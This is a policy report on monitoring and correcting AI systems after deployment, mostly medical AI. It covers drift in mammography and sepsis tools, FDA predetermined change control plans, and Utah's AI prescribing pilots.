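# Fitting feedback-based oversight of AI systems into existing institutions

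## What feedback-based oversight is and which institutions it has to fit

Feedback-based oversight means supervising an AI system while people are using it. Someone measures how the system performs, judges whether that is good enough, corrects the system if it isn't, and checks that the correction worked. This cycle, called an oversight loop in this report, then repeats. Oversight has to continue after release because an AI system can get worse even when nobody changes it. But regulators, courts and public agencies mostly approve a product once, write a rule through a set procedure, or step in after somebody has proved harm.

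*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries and colleagues) tested Mia, a commercial program that reads mammograms (breast X-rays) and marks the women who should come back for tests, on three years of past screening images from north-east Scotland. While the X-ray machines ran version 1.7 of their own software, Mia would have recalled between 8% and 13% of women each month. After four of the five machines moved to version 1.8, the monthly figure rose to between 24% and 39%, although Mia had not changed and the human first readers recalled roughly as many women as before. No patient was affected because the images were old, but in live use many healthy women would have been called back.

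Such upgrades are routine. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected data on 498 UK machines and found that each of the seven models in use had two to seven versions of its workstation software running within little more than a year.

Often a system's performance changes more slowly, because its data, users or surroundings have changed. This gradual change is called drift. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict which veterans will be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. The share of flagged veterans who were admitted or died in that time fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, and false warnings rose by about 18,000. There was no significant drift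 up to 2018, and much of the shift in the data came with the pandemic.

### Where the loop breaks

Counting errors requires ground truth, meaning the correct answer or real outcome to score the output against, and this can take years to arrive. De Vries and colleagues treated a woman as a confirmed negative only after a clear screen three years later. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a test of Google's mammography system on British images, used 39 months of follow-up. When the researchers then ran the system on live cases at 12 sites, the data had shifted enough that the system needed a new threshold. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of expert opinion and literature for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the lack of good ground truth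 among the main barriers to knowing whether a system still works.

Written text may have no single right answer. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, point out that clinicians would have to compare each AI-written note with the source evidence, while one vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. Developers therefore use other AI models as graders. Across eight grader designs, the models did little better than chance at telling an intact note from the same note with a fact removed.

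For radiology, five professional societies suggest an easier substitute in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, which is to compare the program's answer with the radiologist's final report. This works less well if the radiologist saw the program's answer first. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced readers. If the program reports alone, there is no radiologist's report to compare it with. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* describes a sensible alternative for that case, in which radiologists re-read a random selection of the images that the program called normal.

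Acting on a system's advice can also distort measurements of its performance. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers a program that predicts which patients will be back in hospital within 30 days. Doctors book follow-up appointments for the patients it flags, and some of these appointments prevent readmissions. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the program flags 100 patients, that 40 of them would have returned without an appointment, and that the appointments keep 20 of those 40 at home. Anyone counting outcomes would then see 20 correct warnings instead of 40, and the program would look half as good because doctors had used its warnings to prevent readmissions.

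The opposite case, in which a model does harm while its measured accuracy improves, is worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that rations palliative radiotherapy by predicted survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But those tumours respond best to radiation, so the untreated patients die even sooner, and the model's measured ability to tell the two groups apart goes up. The paper also proves that, in a simplified setting, a model whose stated probabilities match reality both before and after release has changed no outcomes, so it was useless for deciding treatment. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a system is helping. That also requires knowing how people made the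 decision before, or randomising some patients so that their treatment no longer depends on the score.

Even when a measurement is clear, somebody has to decide whether it shows a problem. In spring 2020, a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, began to alert more often. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reported 43% more alerts a day three weeks after the first Covid case than three weeks before it, although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April after nurses complained. The program may have been right to alert more, since the remaining patients were sicker, but the study did not measure accuracy. The burden on staff was reason enough to pause the alerts, but it did not show what to repair.

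Michigan could at least switch its system off. In Scotland the vendor calculated Mia's new thresholds, and it needed images of 35 more cancers to do so because the upgraded machines had produced too few. The Mayo Clinic, by contrast, wrote its 17 radiology algorithms itself. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the weekly run count of one program fell to zero. Staff traced the fault to a renamed scan label and ran the program on request until they had changed the routing rules. They retired another program when they found that an alternative was available. Repairs were quick because one organisation held both the data and the power to act, but the faults were also easy to spot, since staff can see that a run count is zero without ground truth.

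Fixes can also fail or do harm. Abou Mrad and colleagues report a case in which a new prompt cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points, according to the AI grader, but also cut correct diagnoses by between 2 and 58 points, depending on the model. Kolla and colleagues retrained the veterans' score without the inputs that had shifted most, and the drift was no smaller. Many hospitals that use the sepsis program mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* modelled muting at one regional health system and found that the program's ability to pick out sepsis patients dropped to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, because early false alarms had silenced the later alerts that mattered.

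### Correcting a system and revising a rule

A system correction is a change to one AI system or its use, such as raising Mia's threshold from 0.27, which suited the older software, to 0.43 for images from upgraded machines. Restricting or withdrawing a system also counts. Such a correction doesn't help the next screening centre that installs the upgrade. Helping that centre requires a rule revision, which is a change to the law, guidance or standard by which people judge systems, prompted by what monitoring has shown. For example, a new rule could bar X-ray upgrades until the AI vendor has rechecked its thresholds.

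Some problems that look like the first kind are really the second. After the correction, Mia would have caught 277 of 303 cancers, against 261 for the first human reader. It would still have recalled 13% of women, above the UK standard of less than 9%. But that standard is for a service in which two people read each image and a third settles disagreements. Resetting the program can't determine whether the same limit is right for a program reading alone, because that is a question about the standard.

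A correction to an AI system can rest on evidence about one product, and staff can often reverse it in a day. A rule revision binds companies and hospitals that had no part in the fault, so it needs evidence from many places and a procedure that lets them object. Researchers have long studied adaptive regulation, in which rules change as evidence comes in, but revising a rule still takes longer than correcting a system.

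### What delay costs

Loop time is the time from the start of a fault until someone has shown that a correction works. In an invented example, a program sorts incoming cases into urgent and routine, makes 1,000 decisions a week and gets 5% of them wrong. One day the error rate rises to 8%. Staff can establish the right answer for 40 randomly chosen cases a week, so the loop time depends partly on how many cases they need to check before they can tell that the error rate has risen.

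*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) makes the case for treating this as a statistical test, and the standard formula is short:

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

Here $p_0$ is the old error rate (0.05) and $p_1$ the new one (0.08). Accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm gives $z_{1-\alpha} = 1.645$, and wanting an 80% chance of catching a real rise to 8% gives $z_{1-\beta} = 0.842$. The sum in the numerator is 0.587. Dividing by 0.03 and squaring gives 382.6, so staff need 383 labelled cases, or about 10 weeks' worth. (The handbook page NIST's *Sample sizes required* sets the problem up for a change in either direction; the version here looks only for a rise.)

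The fault produces 30 extra errors a week. Suppose an outside review of the fix takes 13 weeks, including a test on cases the developer has not seen, and rollout takes 2.

| | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting 383 labelled cases | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Review | 13 weeks | none |
| Rollout | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Total | 25 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Extra errors | about 750 | about 360 |

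The 12 weeks slightly understate the time the unreviewed route takes, because they don't include checking whether the fix works. Showing that the rate has come back down from 8% to 5% takes another 441 labelled cases by the same formula, or about 11 more weeks. The example also assumes that the right answers arrive at once. With the veterans' score they take 90 days, which would add nearly 13 weeks to either column. Smaller faults take far longer to detect. A rise from 5% to 6% needs about 3,118 cases, or a year and a half at this pace. Staff could test every week instead of waiting, but repeated tests produce more false alarms unless staff use a method designed for repeated testing, such as a control chart with an alarm line set for the whole period.

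Waiting for review therefore adds 390 errors. Whether review is still worthwhile depends on how often updates do harm and how long the harm lasts. Let $q$ be the chance that an unreviewed update is harmful, $h$ the extra errors it causes each week, and $D$ the weeks until staff notice and undo it. If review catches every bad update and all errors matter equally, it prevents more errors than it adds when $q \times h \times D$ is more than 390. (This ignores the time for a second attempt, which is needed with or without review.) An update that adds 100 errors a week causes at most 200 errors if staff undo it within two weeks, so review isn't worth the wait. If the update runs for half a year, it causes 2,600 errors, and review is worthwhile when more than about 15% of updates are that bad.

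A large harm that shows up in the measured error rate will probably not last half a year. At a 15% error rate, one week's 40 labelled cases would contain about six errors where staff expect two. Review is most useful against harm that the monitor doesn't count, like the diagnoses lost while everyone was watching overconfidence, and harm that nobody can undo. Abou Mrad and colleagues would ask for a blinded comparison and a monitored rollout for a narrow, low-risk change, and a forward-looking trial in real use for a broad change that is hard to reverse. Pausing the system during the review also affects how worthwhile the review is, provided people can manage without the system.

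### What institutions expect, and why

Pre-market approval is permission that a maker must get before selling a product or putting it to use. It makes sense for medical devices because patients can't test a device for themselves, some injuries are permanent, and a company has a strong incentive to produce evidence while its sales depend on it. The regulator needs a fixed thing to approve, because evidence about one version may not hold for the next. TRENDS Research's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this a checkpoint model, in which officials presume that an approved product complies unless something goes visibly wrong. Mia's recall rate tripled even though it had its European conformity mark and hadn't changed, because its performance depended on another company's machine. When a product does change, each change may need new approval, so some regulators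 now approve planned changes in advance.

People also expect to know the rules before anyone holds them to account. In the United States, federal agencies make most binding rules by notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposal, takes comments from anyone, considers them and explains its final choice. The procedure brings in facts that officials lack, and it gives a say to people who must obey a rule whose details no elected legislature voted on. It can take years, and it fits badly with an error limit that changes whenever monitoring turns up something new.

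Before an authority acts against one company or person, for example by withdrawing a licence, it normally has to give notice of its reasons and hear the reply. In an emergency, it may act first and hold the hearing afterwards. The Michigan alerts are a fair argument for the hearing, because a 43% jump looks damning even though there may have been nothing wrong with the program.

Judicial review comes last. A court checks whether the agency stayed within its powers, followed the procedure and gave reasons that fit the evidence, but it does not usually redo the technical judgment. To do this, the court needs a record of what officials knew and why they made their decision. A system that engineers retrain every week may leave no such record. Tools for keeping these records exist, but *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies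 and found that the tools rarely connect signals from a running system to human accountability and evidence of compliance.

All of this depends on an authority separate from the developer, because a company that evaluates its own system has an interest in the result. The Scottish study had this separation on a small scale. The vendor ran Mia without knowing which women had cancer, and university researchers scored the results where the vendor could not access them. Independent evaluators see less of a system than its developer can, and sometimes no monitoring data exists for them to examine. TRENDS Research cites a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and 9% of small companies, monitored the AI systems they had in use for accuracy, drift and misuse.

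The eight cases that follow, from medical devices to the most capable general-purpose models, differ on nearly all of these points. The questions to ask about each are what anyone measures, who can see the results, who can order a correction, how long the feedback loop takes, and what, if anything, changes the rule itself.

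## Medical devices in the United States and changes approved in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment. By June 2026 it had authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, mostly for radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA does not regulate software that only stores records or runs a hospital's administration. It also does not regulate some software that advises doctors, provided they can check the basis for the advice themselves.

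### Why a changed device needs a new application

FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines the route to market. Most AI devices are in the middle risk class. Their makers usually file a 510(k) notification to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. FDA compares the two devices' intended use, technology and test results. The maker of a new type of device with low or moderate risk can file a De Novo request instead. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence from the maker.

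On every route, FDA judges the device at one moment and expects it to stay much the same afterwards. If the maker later wants a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally has to file a new 510(k), or a supplement if the device went through premarket approval. This is awkward for AI because retraining a model on new data can change its answer for any patient, even when the maker intended only a small improvement. FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting the time it spends waiting for the company to answer questions. A company that faces this review for every update has a reason to hold back improvements and release them together, or to leave a known weakness unfixed until the next big release.

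### How a plan for future changes works

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lists future changes that a device maker may carry out without a new application. FDA authorises the plan together with the device. The agency introduced the idea in a 2019 discussion paper and returned to it in a 2021 action plan, according to *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar for companies. In 2022 Congress gave these plans a legal basis in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets FDA approve or clear them for devices with or without AI and requires no further application for changes consistent with the plan.

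FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023, took comments and issued the final version in December 2024. The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which FDA reissued in August 2025. The final guidance came more than five years after the first proposal, although FDA was already authorising plans for AI devices in 2023. The guidance makes recommendations, and only the statute binds companies.

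A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change, and which results count as a pass. In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol limits the risks. For instance, the maker of a mammography program like Mia might list resetting the recall threshold after an upgrade to the X-ray machines. Its protocol could require a minimum number of cancers among the test images and set a maximum recall rate.

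Plans are optional and cover only changes that would otherwise need a new application. FDA's reviewers decide case by case what they will accept. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a plan does not give blanket permission for a device to keep learning by itself, for new medical uses, or for swapping in any model the maker likes. A plan also applies to only one version of the device. If the maker makes a significant change that the plan doesn't cover, it needs a new application and has to establish the plan again. Changing the plan itself generally needs FDA's review too.

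Before releasing an update, the maker checks that the change is on the list, that its engineers followed the protocol's methods and that the results met the targets. If so, it records the analysis in its own quality files and releases the update without another FDA review. If the update misses a target, the plan doesn't cover it. The maker can then drop the update or assess it under the ordinary rules, which will usually mean a new application, because plans include only changes that would otherwise have needed one. The maker judges its own results, so the safeguard is that FDA agreed to the methods and targets beforehand.

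FDA also stops these unreviewed updates from becoming the baseline for other products. If another company's 510(k) relies on a device with a PCCP, the company must compare its product with the version FDA authorised, not a version later changed under the plan.

### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve, a program from the Californian company Imvaria, reads chest CT scans and indicates whether a patient has idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors struggle to tell IPF from more than 200 other lung diseases, and sometimes resort to a surgical biopsy, which carries a risk of death. The FDA authorised Fibresolve through a De Novo request in 2024, with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), which Imvaria staff co-wrote, describes version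 2, made under that plan.

Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air a person can blow out after a full breath), and combines the two models' answers. If any of this extra information is missing, the program uses version 1.

The plan specified what kinds of changes Imvaria could make and how, and it barred the company from using the same patients for training and testing. It also set targets for sensitivity, the share of IPF patients the program identifies, and specificity, the share of other patients it correctly leaves unflagged. Version 2 had to meet the same targets as the original, with sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. Imvaria also had to show, allowing for chance, that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure.

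A floor of 30% is stricter than it sounds because the test included only 83 IPF patients. At the usual 5% significance level, an update would have to identify about 33 of them to show that its true sensitivity is above 30%. Version 1 identified 34, so version 2 could miss only one more patient and still pass.

The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients from two US centres. Surgical tissue supported the final diagnosis for 94.7% of them. The results below also cover the 137 patients who had the thin-slice scans that Fibresolve is meant for.

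| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All patients: sensitivity | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| All patients: specificity | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |
| Thin-slice scans: sensitivity | 22 of 40 (55.0%) | 23 of 40 (57.5%) |
| Thin-slice scans: specificity | 80 of 97 (82.5%) | 82 of 97 (84.5%) |

Version 2 passed because the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, well inside the 10-point margin. It is less clear whether version 2 is better than version 1. The two versions disagreed about 10 of the 300 patients, and judging by the figures, version 2 was correct for eight of them and version 1 for two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, each version found only 11.8% of the IPF cases,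 so the extra information did not help with early disease.

These were the same 300 patients whose results had supported the authorisation of version 1. Reusing them makes the comparison precise, because differences between patients cancel out. But doctors collected the cases between 2005 and 2018, so the test is weak evidence about today's patients and scanners. And if a company keeps testing updates on the same patients, one may eventually pass by luck.

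Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that an improvement like this could have taken years to reach patients under the old rules, and that a plan makes the wait much shorter. That is plausible, since Imvaria needed neither a new clinical study nor a second FDA review. In the loop-time example above, a PCCP would remove the 13 weeks of review but not the 10 weeks staff spend collecting cases before they know anything is wrong.

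### Why so few devices have a plan

*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The public documents included a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, arrangements for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. FDA's reviewers see the whole plan, so these gaps affect what hospitals and patients can find out.

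Hospital staff who see a program's results shift need to know whether the maker has just updated it. Of the makers with a notification plan, 70% would use the labelling or instructions to announce a change, and 30% would write to customers directly. Over half would use more than one method.

*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review that runs to April 2026, found change control plans for 34 of 870 radiology devices, about 4%. FDA cleared 22 of the 34 in 2025, so use is growing. Scored against FDA's guidance, the public documents averaged 5 points out of 8, and some scored zero. The review found no mention in any public summary of continuous performance monitoring or of a level of drift that would trigger retraining. For nine devices, FDA's database did not match the device's summary.

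Timing partly explains the low use. Most of the period that Dabek and colleagues studied came before the final guidance. MiRa Jacobs, who heads digital health policy in FDA's device centre, has also described the plans as still in early development, according to Citeline's *PCCPs, International Harmonization, Nutrition Labels And More AI Updates From FDLI*. Inexperience seems a weaker explanation, because makers with very different amounts of experience had obtained plans. Dabek and colleagues conclude that the barriers are still unidentified.

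The comments on the 2023 draft come closest to showing the device makers' views. FDA says most of them asked for clarification. Commenters wanted to know which products the guidance covered, how to make a change under a plan, and how to monitor a device as part of one. They also asked FDA to allow more kinds of change and to give more examples. This suggests that companies were unsure what FDA would accept.

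The design of the plans may also discourage makers from using them. A company has to describe a change and how it will test it before knowing what problems will turn up in use, and it must still apply to FDA if it makes even one significant change outside the plan. Some makers may have had no large changes in mind, and small ones need no application with or without a plan. Others may have hoped to be exempted from the 510(k) process, since FDA was considering a petition to exempt some radiology software. The agency has since rejected the petition.

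Critics put more of the blame on the regulators. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, argue that US and EU authorities specify what makers must do without explaining how to do it. A company writing a plan has to work out which measurement should trigger an update, how bad a result has to be, how to test for drift and what records would satisfy an inspector. The radiology review recommends that FDA make standardised public reporting of such details a condition of authorising a plan. That would help hospitals, but it would also give makers more to write, so it might not raise the number of plans.

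### Why FDA rarely sees a device getting worse

A PCCP governs how a company changes a device once it has decided to. FDA relies mainly on reports of individual events to notice that a device needs changing. A manufacturer has to report when it learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause one if it happened again.

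A gradual decline does not fit this description. Fibresolve missed 46 of the 83 IPF patients in its own test, so one more missed patient is not unusual. If the share of missed patients rose from 55% to 65%, the program would be clearly worse, but nobody could tell which patients it would have caught before. Only someone who counted all the cases would see the decline, and the reporting rules don't require anyone to do that.

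Babic and colleagues, cited by Afdideh and colleagues, analysed the FDA's adverse-event database and found 943 events for 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Little more than one report per device in 14 years could mean that the devices are very safe, or that doctors don't recognise a wrong answer from software as an event to report. Babic and colleagues judged the reporting system inadequate for assessing these devices, partly because drift does not count as an adverse event.

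A recall in the United States can be a repair or a software update as well as a withdrawal. Makers start most recalls voluntarily, though FDA can order one if it finds a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 AI devices that FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them were involved in 182 recall events, most commonly because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that testing before sale had missed faults. Slow drift would take longer to appear, and without measurements it might never lead to a recall.

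The data that would reveal drift are mostly in hospitals. Fibresolve runs in the cloud, so Imvaria's software receives the scan and produces the answer, but the biopsy results and final diagnosis are in the patient's records. In the test group, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days. Even if every hospital sent its diagnoses to Imvaria, the company would have to wait about seven months to score half of the answers from any given week. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries involving a device, but reporting malfunctions is voluntary. A hospital that notices a decline can stop using the program without having to warn other hospitals.

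Someone must also have the authority to stop a program. Marcus Schabacker, who runs the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, urged hospitals in November 2026 to decide who has that authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) separates the questions of who can override a single answer, who can suspend the program across a unit, and who decides that it is safe to switch on again. Schabacker also doubted that a doctor's brief glance at each image offers much protection unless the hospital checks how often doctors catch serious errors.

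In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper for the Paragon Institute, a US think tank, Coleman (2025) proposes closer monitoring only for AI devices whose output is unpredictable and which could do patients meaningful harm. The general safety rules would cover the rest. Some such limit is reasonable, because monitoring takes staff time and a program that sorts files can do less damage than one that looks for cancer. But it is hard to decide which devices are predictable. Mia had not changed when its recall rate tripled, so anyone looking only at the software could have wrongly classed it as predictable.

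### What AEGIS would add

Afdideh and colleagues, most of them at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, propose AEGIS, which turns a plan into rules that a maker's software can apply automatically. Each time a new batch of patient data arrives, AEGIS retrains the model and tests the result on a fixed set of patients. It then approves the new version, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians for review or rejects it. Separately, it checks the version hospitals are using and raises an alarm if that version looks unsafe. The separate check is useful because a company can have a failing product and no acceptable replacement, which a pass or fail for the update would not reveal.

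The researchers tested AEGIS on records from a public sepsis dataset. The original model had a sensitivity of 0.723. AEGIS would reject any version below 0.65 and call in clinicians for any version more than 0.015 below the original. The seventh update scored 0.702, so it went to the clinicians. A maker that checked only the 0.65 floor would have released it. Comparing every update with the original also stops a series of small losses from adding up.

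The next update scored slightly worse, at 0.697, but AEGIS approved it. The researchers had deliberately distorted the newest batch of data, the version in use had failed on that batch, and the rules favour a replacement when the current version fails. That makes sense if the current version really is failing, but a fault in a hospital's data feed could look the same and make it easier for a weaker model to pass.

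AEGIS compares new patients' data with older data on 34 measures, so it can detect drift without waiting for diagnoses. This could catch a change like the X-ray upgrade in Scotland early. The researchers tested it with real patients from a second hospital. At the preset alarm threshold, it raised no false alarms, but it missed the difference between the hospitals in every batch of 100 patients and in 89% of the batches of 200. It needed about 500 patients to catch the difference every time, and a small hospital could wait a long time for that many suitable patients. The method also can't detect a change in how test results relate to outcomes, for example when a new treatment improves the outlook for patients whose results look the same as before.

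A second trial, on brain scans, exposed a problem with fixed test sets. The model outlined tumours, and the researchers scored its overlap with experts' outlines from 0 to 1. AEGIS rejected the eleventh update because it scored 0.707 on the fixed set, below the 0.742 of the version already released. Yet the update scored 0.931 on the newest scans, the highest of any version. Knowing whether patients would have been better off with it would require running the released version on those scans too. A fixed set guards against gradual decline, but over time it becomes less like the device's current patients. The same concern applies to Fibresolve's cases from 2005 to 2018.

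Afdideh and colleagues present AEGIS as a proof of concept. Their thresholds are illustrative, some of the drift was artificial, and no hospital has used the system on live patients. AEGIS also needs a steady supply of cases with reliable expert labels, so a device maker would still have to get the outcomes from hospitals.

### Where FDA's work on monitoring stands

In January 2025 FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the draft discusses plans for monitoring devices after sale to detect drift. FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, to be published if resources allowed. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency moved it to the top list for fiscal 2027 on 1 October 2026, with a target of publishing it no later than September 2027.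 The final version will contain only recommendations, so it won't oblige makers to report a gradual decline in performance.

FDA has also asked how to measure performance in real use, inviting comments on methods from September to December 2025. In August 2026 it issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026), which covers monitoring after sale among other topics. As of June, the agency did not appear to have authorised any such device.

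The most practical step so far is a contract with the nonprofit ECRI to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform over time in the hospitals that use them. Schabacker disclosed it in November, when ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part, and gave no timetable. ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on 3 December 2026. In August, ECRI had already opened its problem-reporting network to AI errors, and it has begun to receive reports. Those reports describe single incidents, so they share the main weakness of FDA's database. Work under the contract could address that weakness if enough hospitals contribute outcomes.

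FDA may need new powers to require such data. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that FDA identify the legal changes it would need to oversee AI devices as it thinks best. Congress then ordered FDA in the 2026 budget to report within 90 days on whether it needs more authority to monitor how these devices perform after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that some argue FDA's existing powers are enough. In October 2026 a senator released a draft bill that would give FDA new powers over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

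## Utah's prescribing pilots, where supervision loosens as results come in

Utah lets a company start treating patients with software that prescribes drugs while a doctor checks every decision. If the company's monthly reports show good results, the state later allows lighter checks. FDA, by contrast, studies a device before sale and sees little of how it performs afterwards. Utah's approach is a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which an authority relaxes its rules for a limited, supervised test. The EU AI Act also provides for sandboxes.

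### How Utah sets a rule aside

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can sign a regulatory mitigation agreement, which adjusts or temporarily sets aside a state rule for one company's product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that normally enforces the rule must also sign, which for prescribing is the Division of Professional Licensing. The first term lasts up to 12 months, and the office may grant up to two 12-month extensions. It can also end an agreement at any time for any reason, and the ordinary rule then applies again.

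State law requires Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to audit each company, and the agreements set the reporting terms. The first prescribing agreement, the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), requires monthly figures on how many requests the AI accepted and refused and how often doctors agreed with it. The company must also send a random sample of cases and report complaints and any harm it learns of. The monthly figures cover all the cases, unlike the event reports FDA relies on, so a gradual decline might show up in them.

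### Doctronic and the argument over renewals

Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. A patient proves their identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. The software checks pharmacy records and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in health. It then sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal to the pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a dose, and its list of about 190 drugs excludes controlled substances.

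Under the original agreement, a doctor would approve every renewal before it was issued for the first 250 patients, and review every renewal after it was issued for the next 1,000. After that, doctors would review 5–10% of renewals each month. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026.

Utah justifies the pilot by arguing that slow renewals leave people without medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites estimates that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take drugs as prescribed, and that 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider. Faster renewals can prevent only some of those deaths, since people also stop taking drugs because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness. Doctronic argues that renewing a blood-pressure drug after two uneventful years takes little clinical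 judgement (Medical Economics, 2026).

Many doctors disagree, and in April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members wrote that every refill requires a new review of doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who skip this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the service launched.

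The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so patients were already getting the normal standard of care. This is a good reason not to suspend the first stage, but it doesn't address the board's worry about the later stages, when patients will get their drugs before a doctor reviews the renewal. Officials promised that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before moving to each of those stages.

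Two weeks later the office responded to one of the critics' main complaints, that the AI doesn't see a patient's full health record. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient collected, but they don't reliably show a failing kidney or a doctor's decision to stop a drug. The office conceded in its memo that this information matters most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic handles. Even so, it recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video visit, and note why any refuse. It pointed out that Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. That comparison is fair for a single refill but weaker for renewals that continue for months.

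The office was stricter about particular drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and adding screening questions and regular doctor's visits for people on blood thinners. The office's published list of contract changes confirms that flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, were removed. Doctors must now also approve 250 prescriptions in each drug group before that group can advance, instead of 250 in total. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported at launch that Doctronic was already counting by group.

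The results so far are limited. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* status page recorded two monthly reports and no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its AI and the doctors above "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who attacked the system found weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later stages. Doctronic's first term ran to October 2026, and continuing beyond it requires a new decision by the office.

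### Nolla's acne pilot

Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because the AI diagnoses patients and chooses their first treatment. Adults with mild to moderate acne pay $4.99 a month, upload photographs of their face and answer questions about their health. The AI can choose only from approved topical treatments. It does not handle severe acne, and staff clinicians treat anyone who needs other medication.

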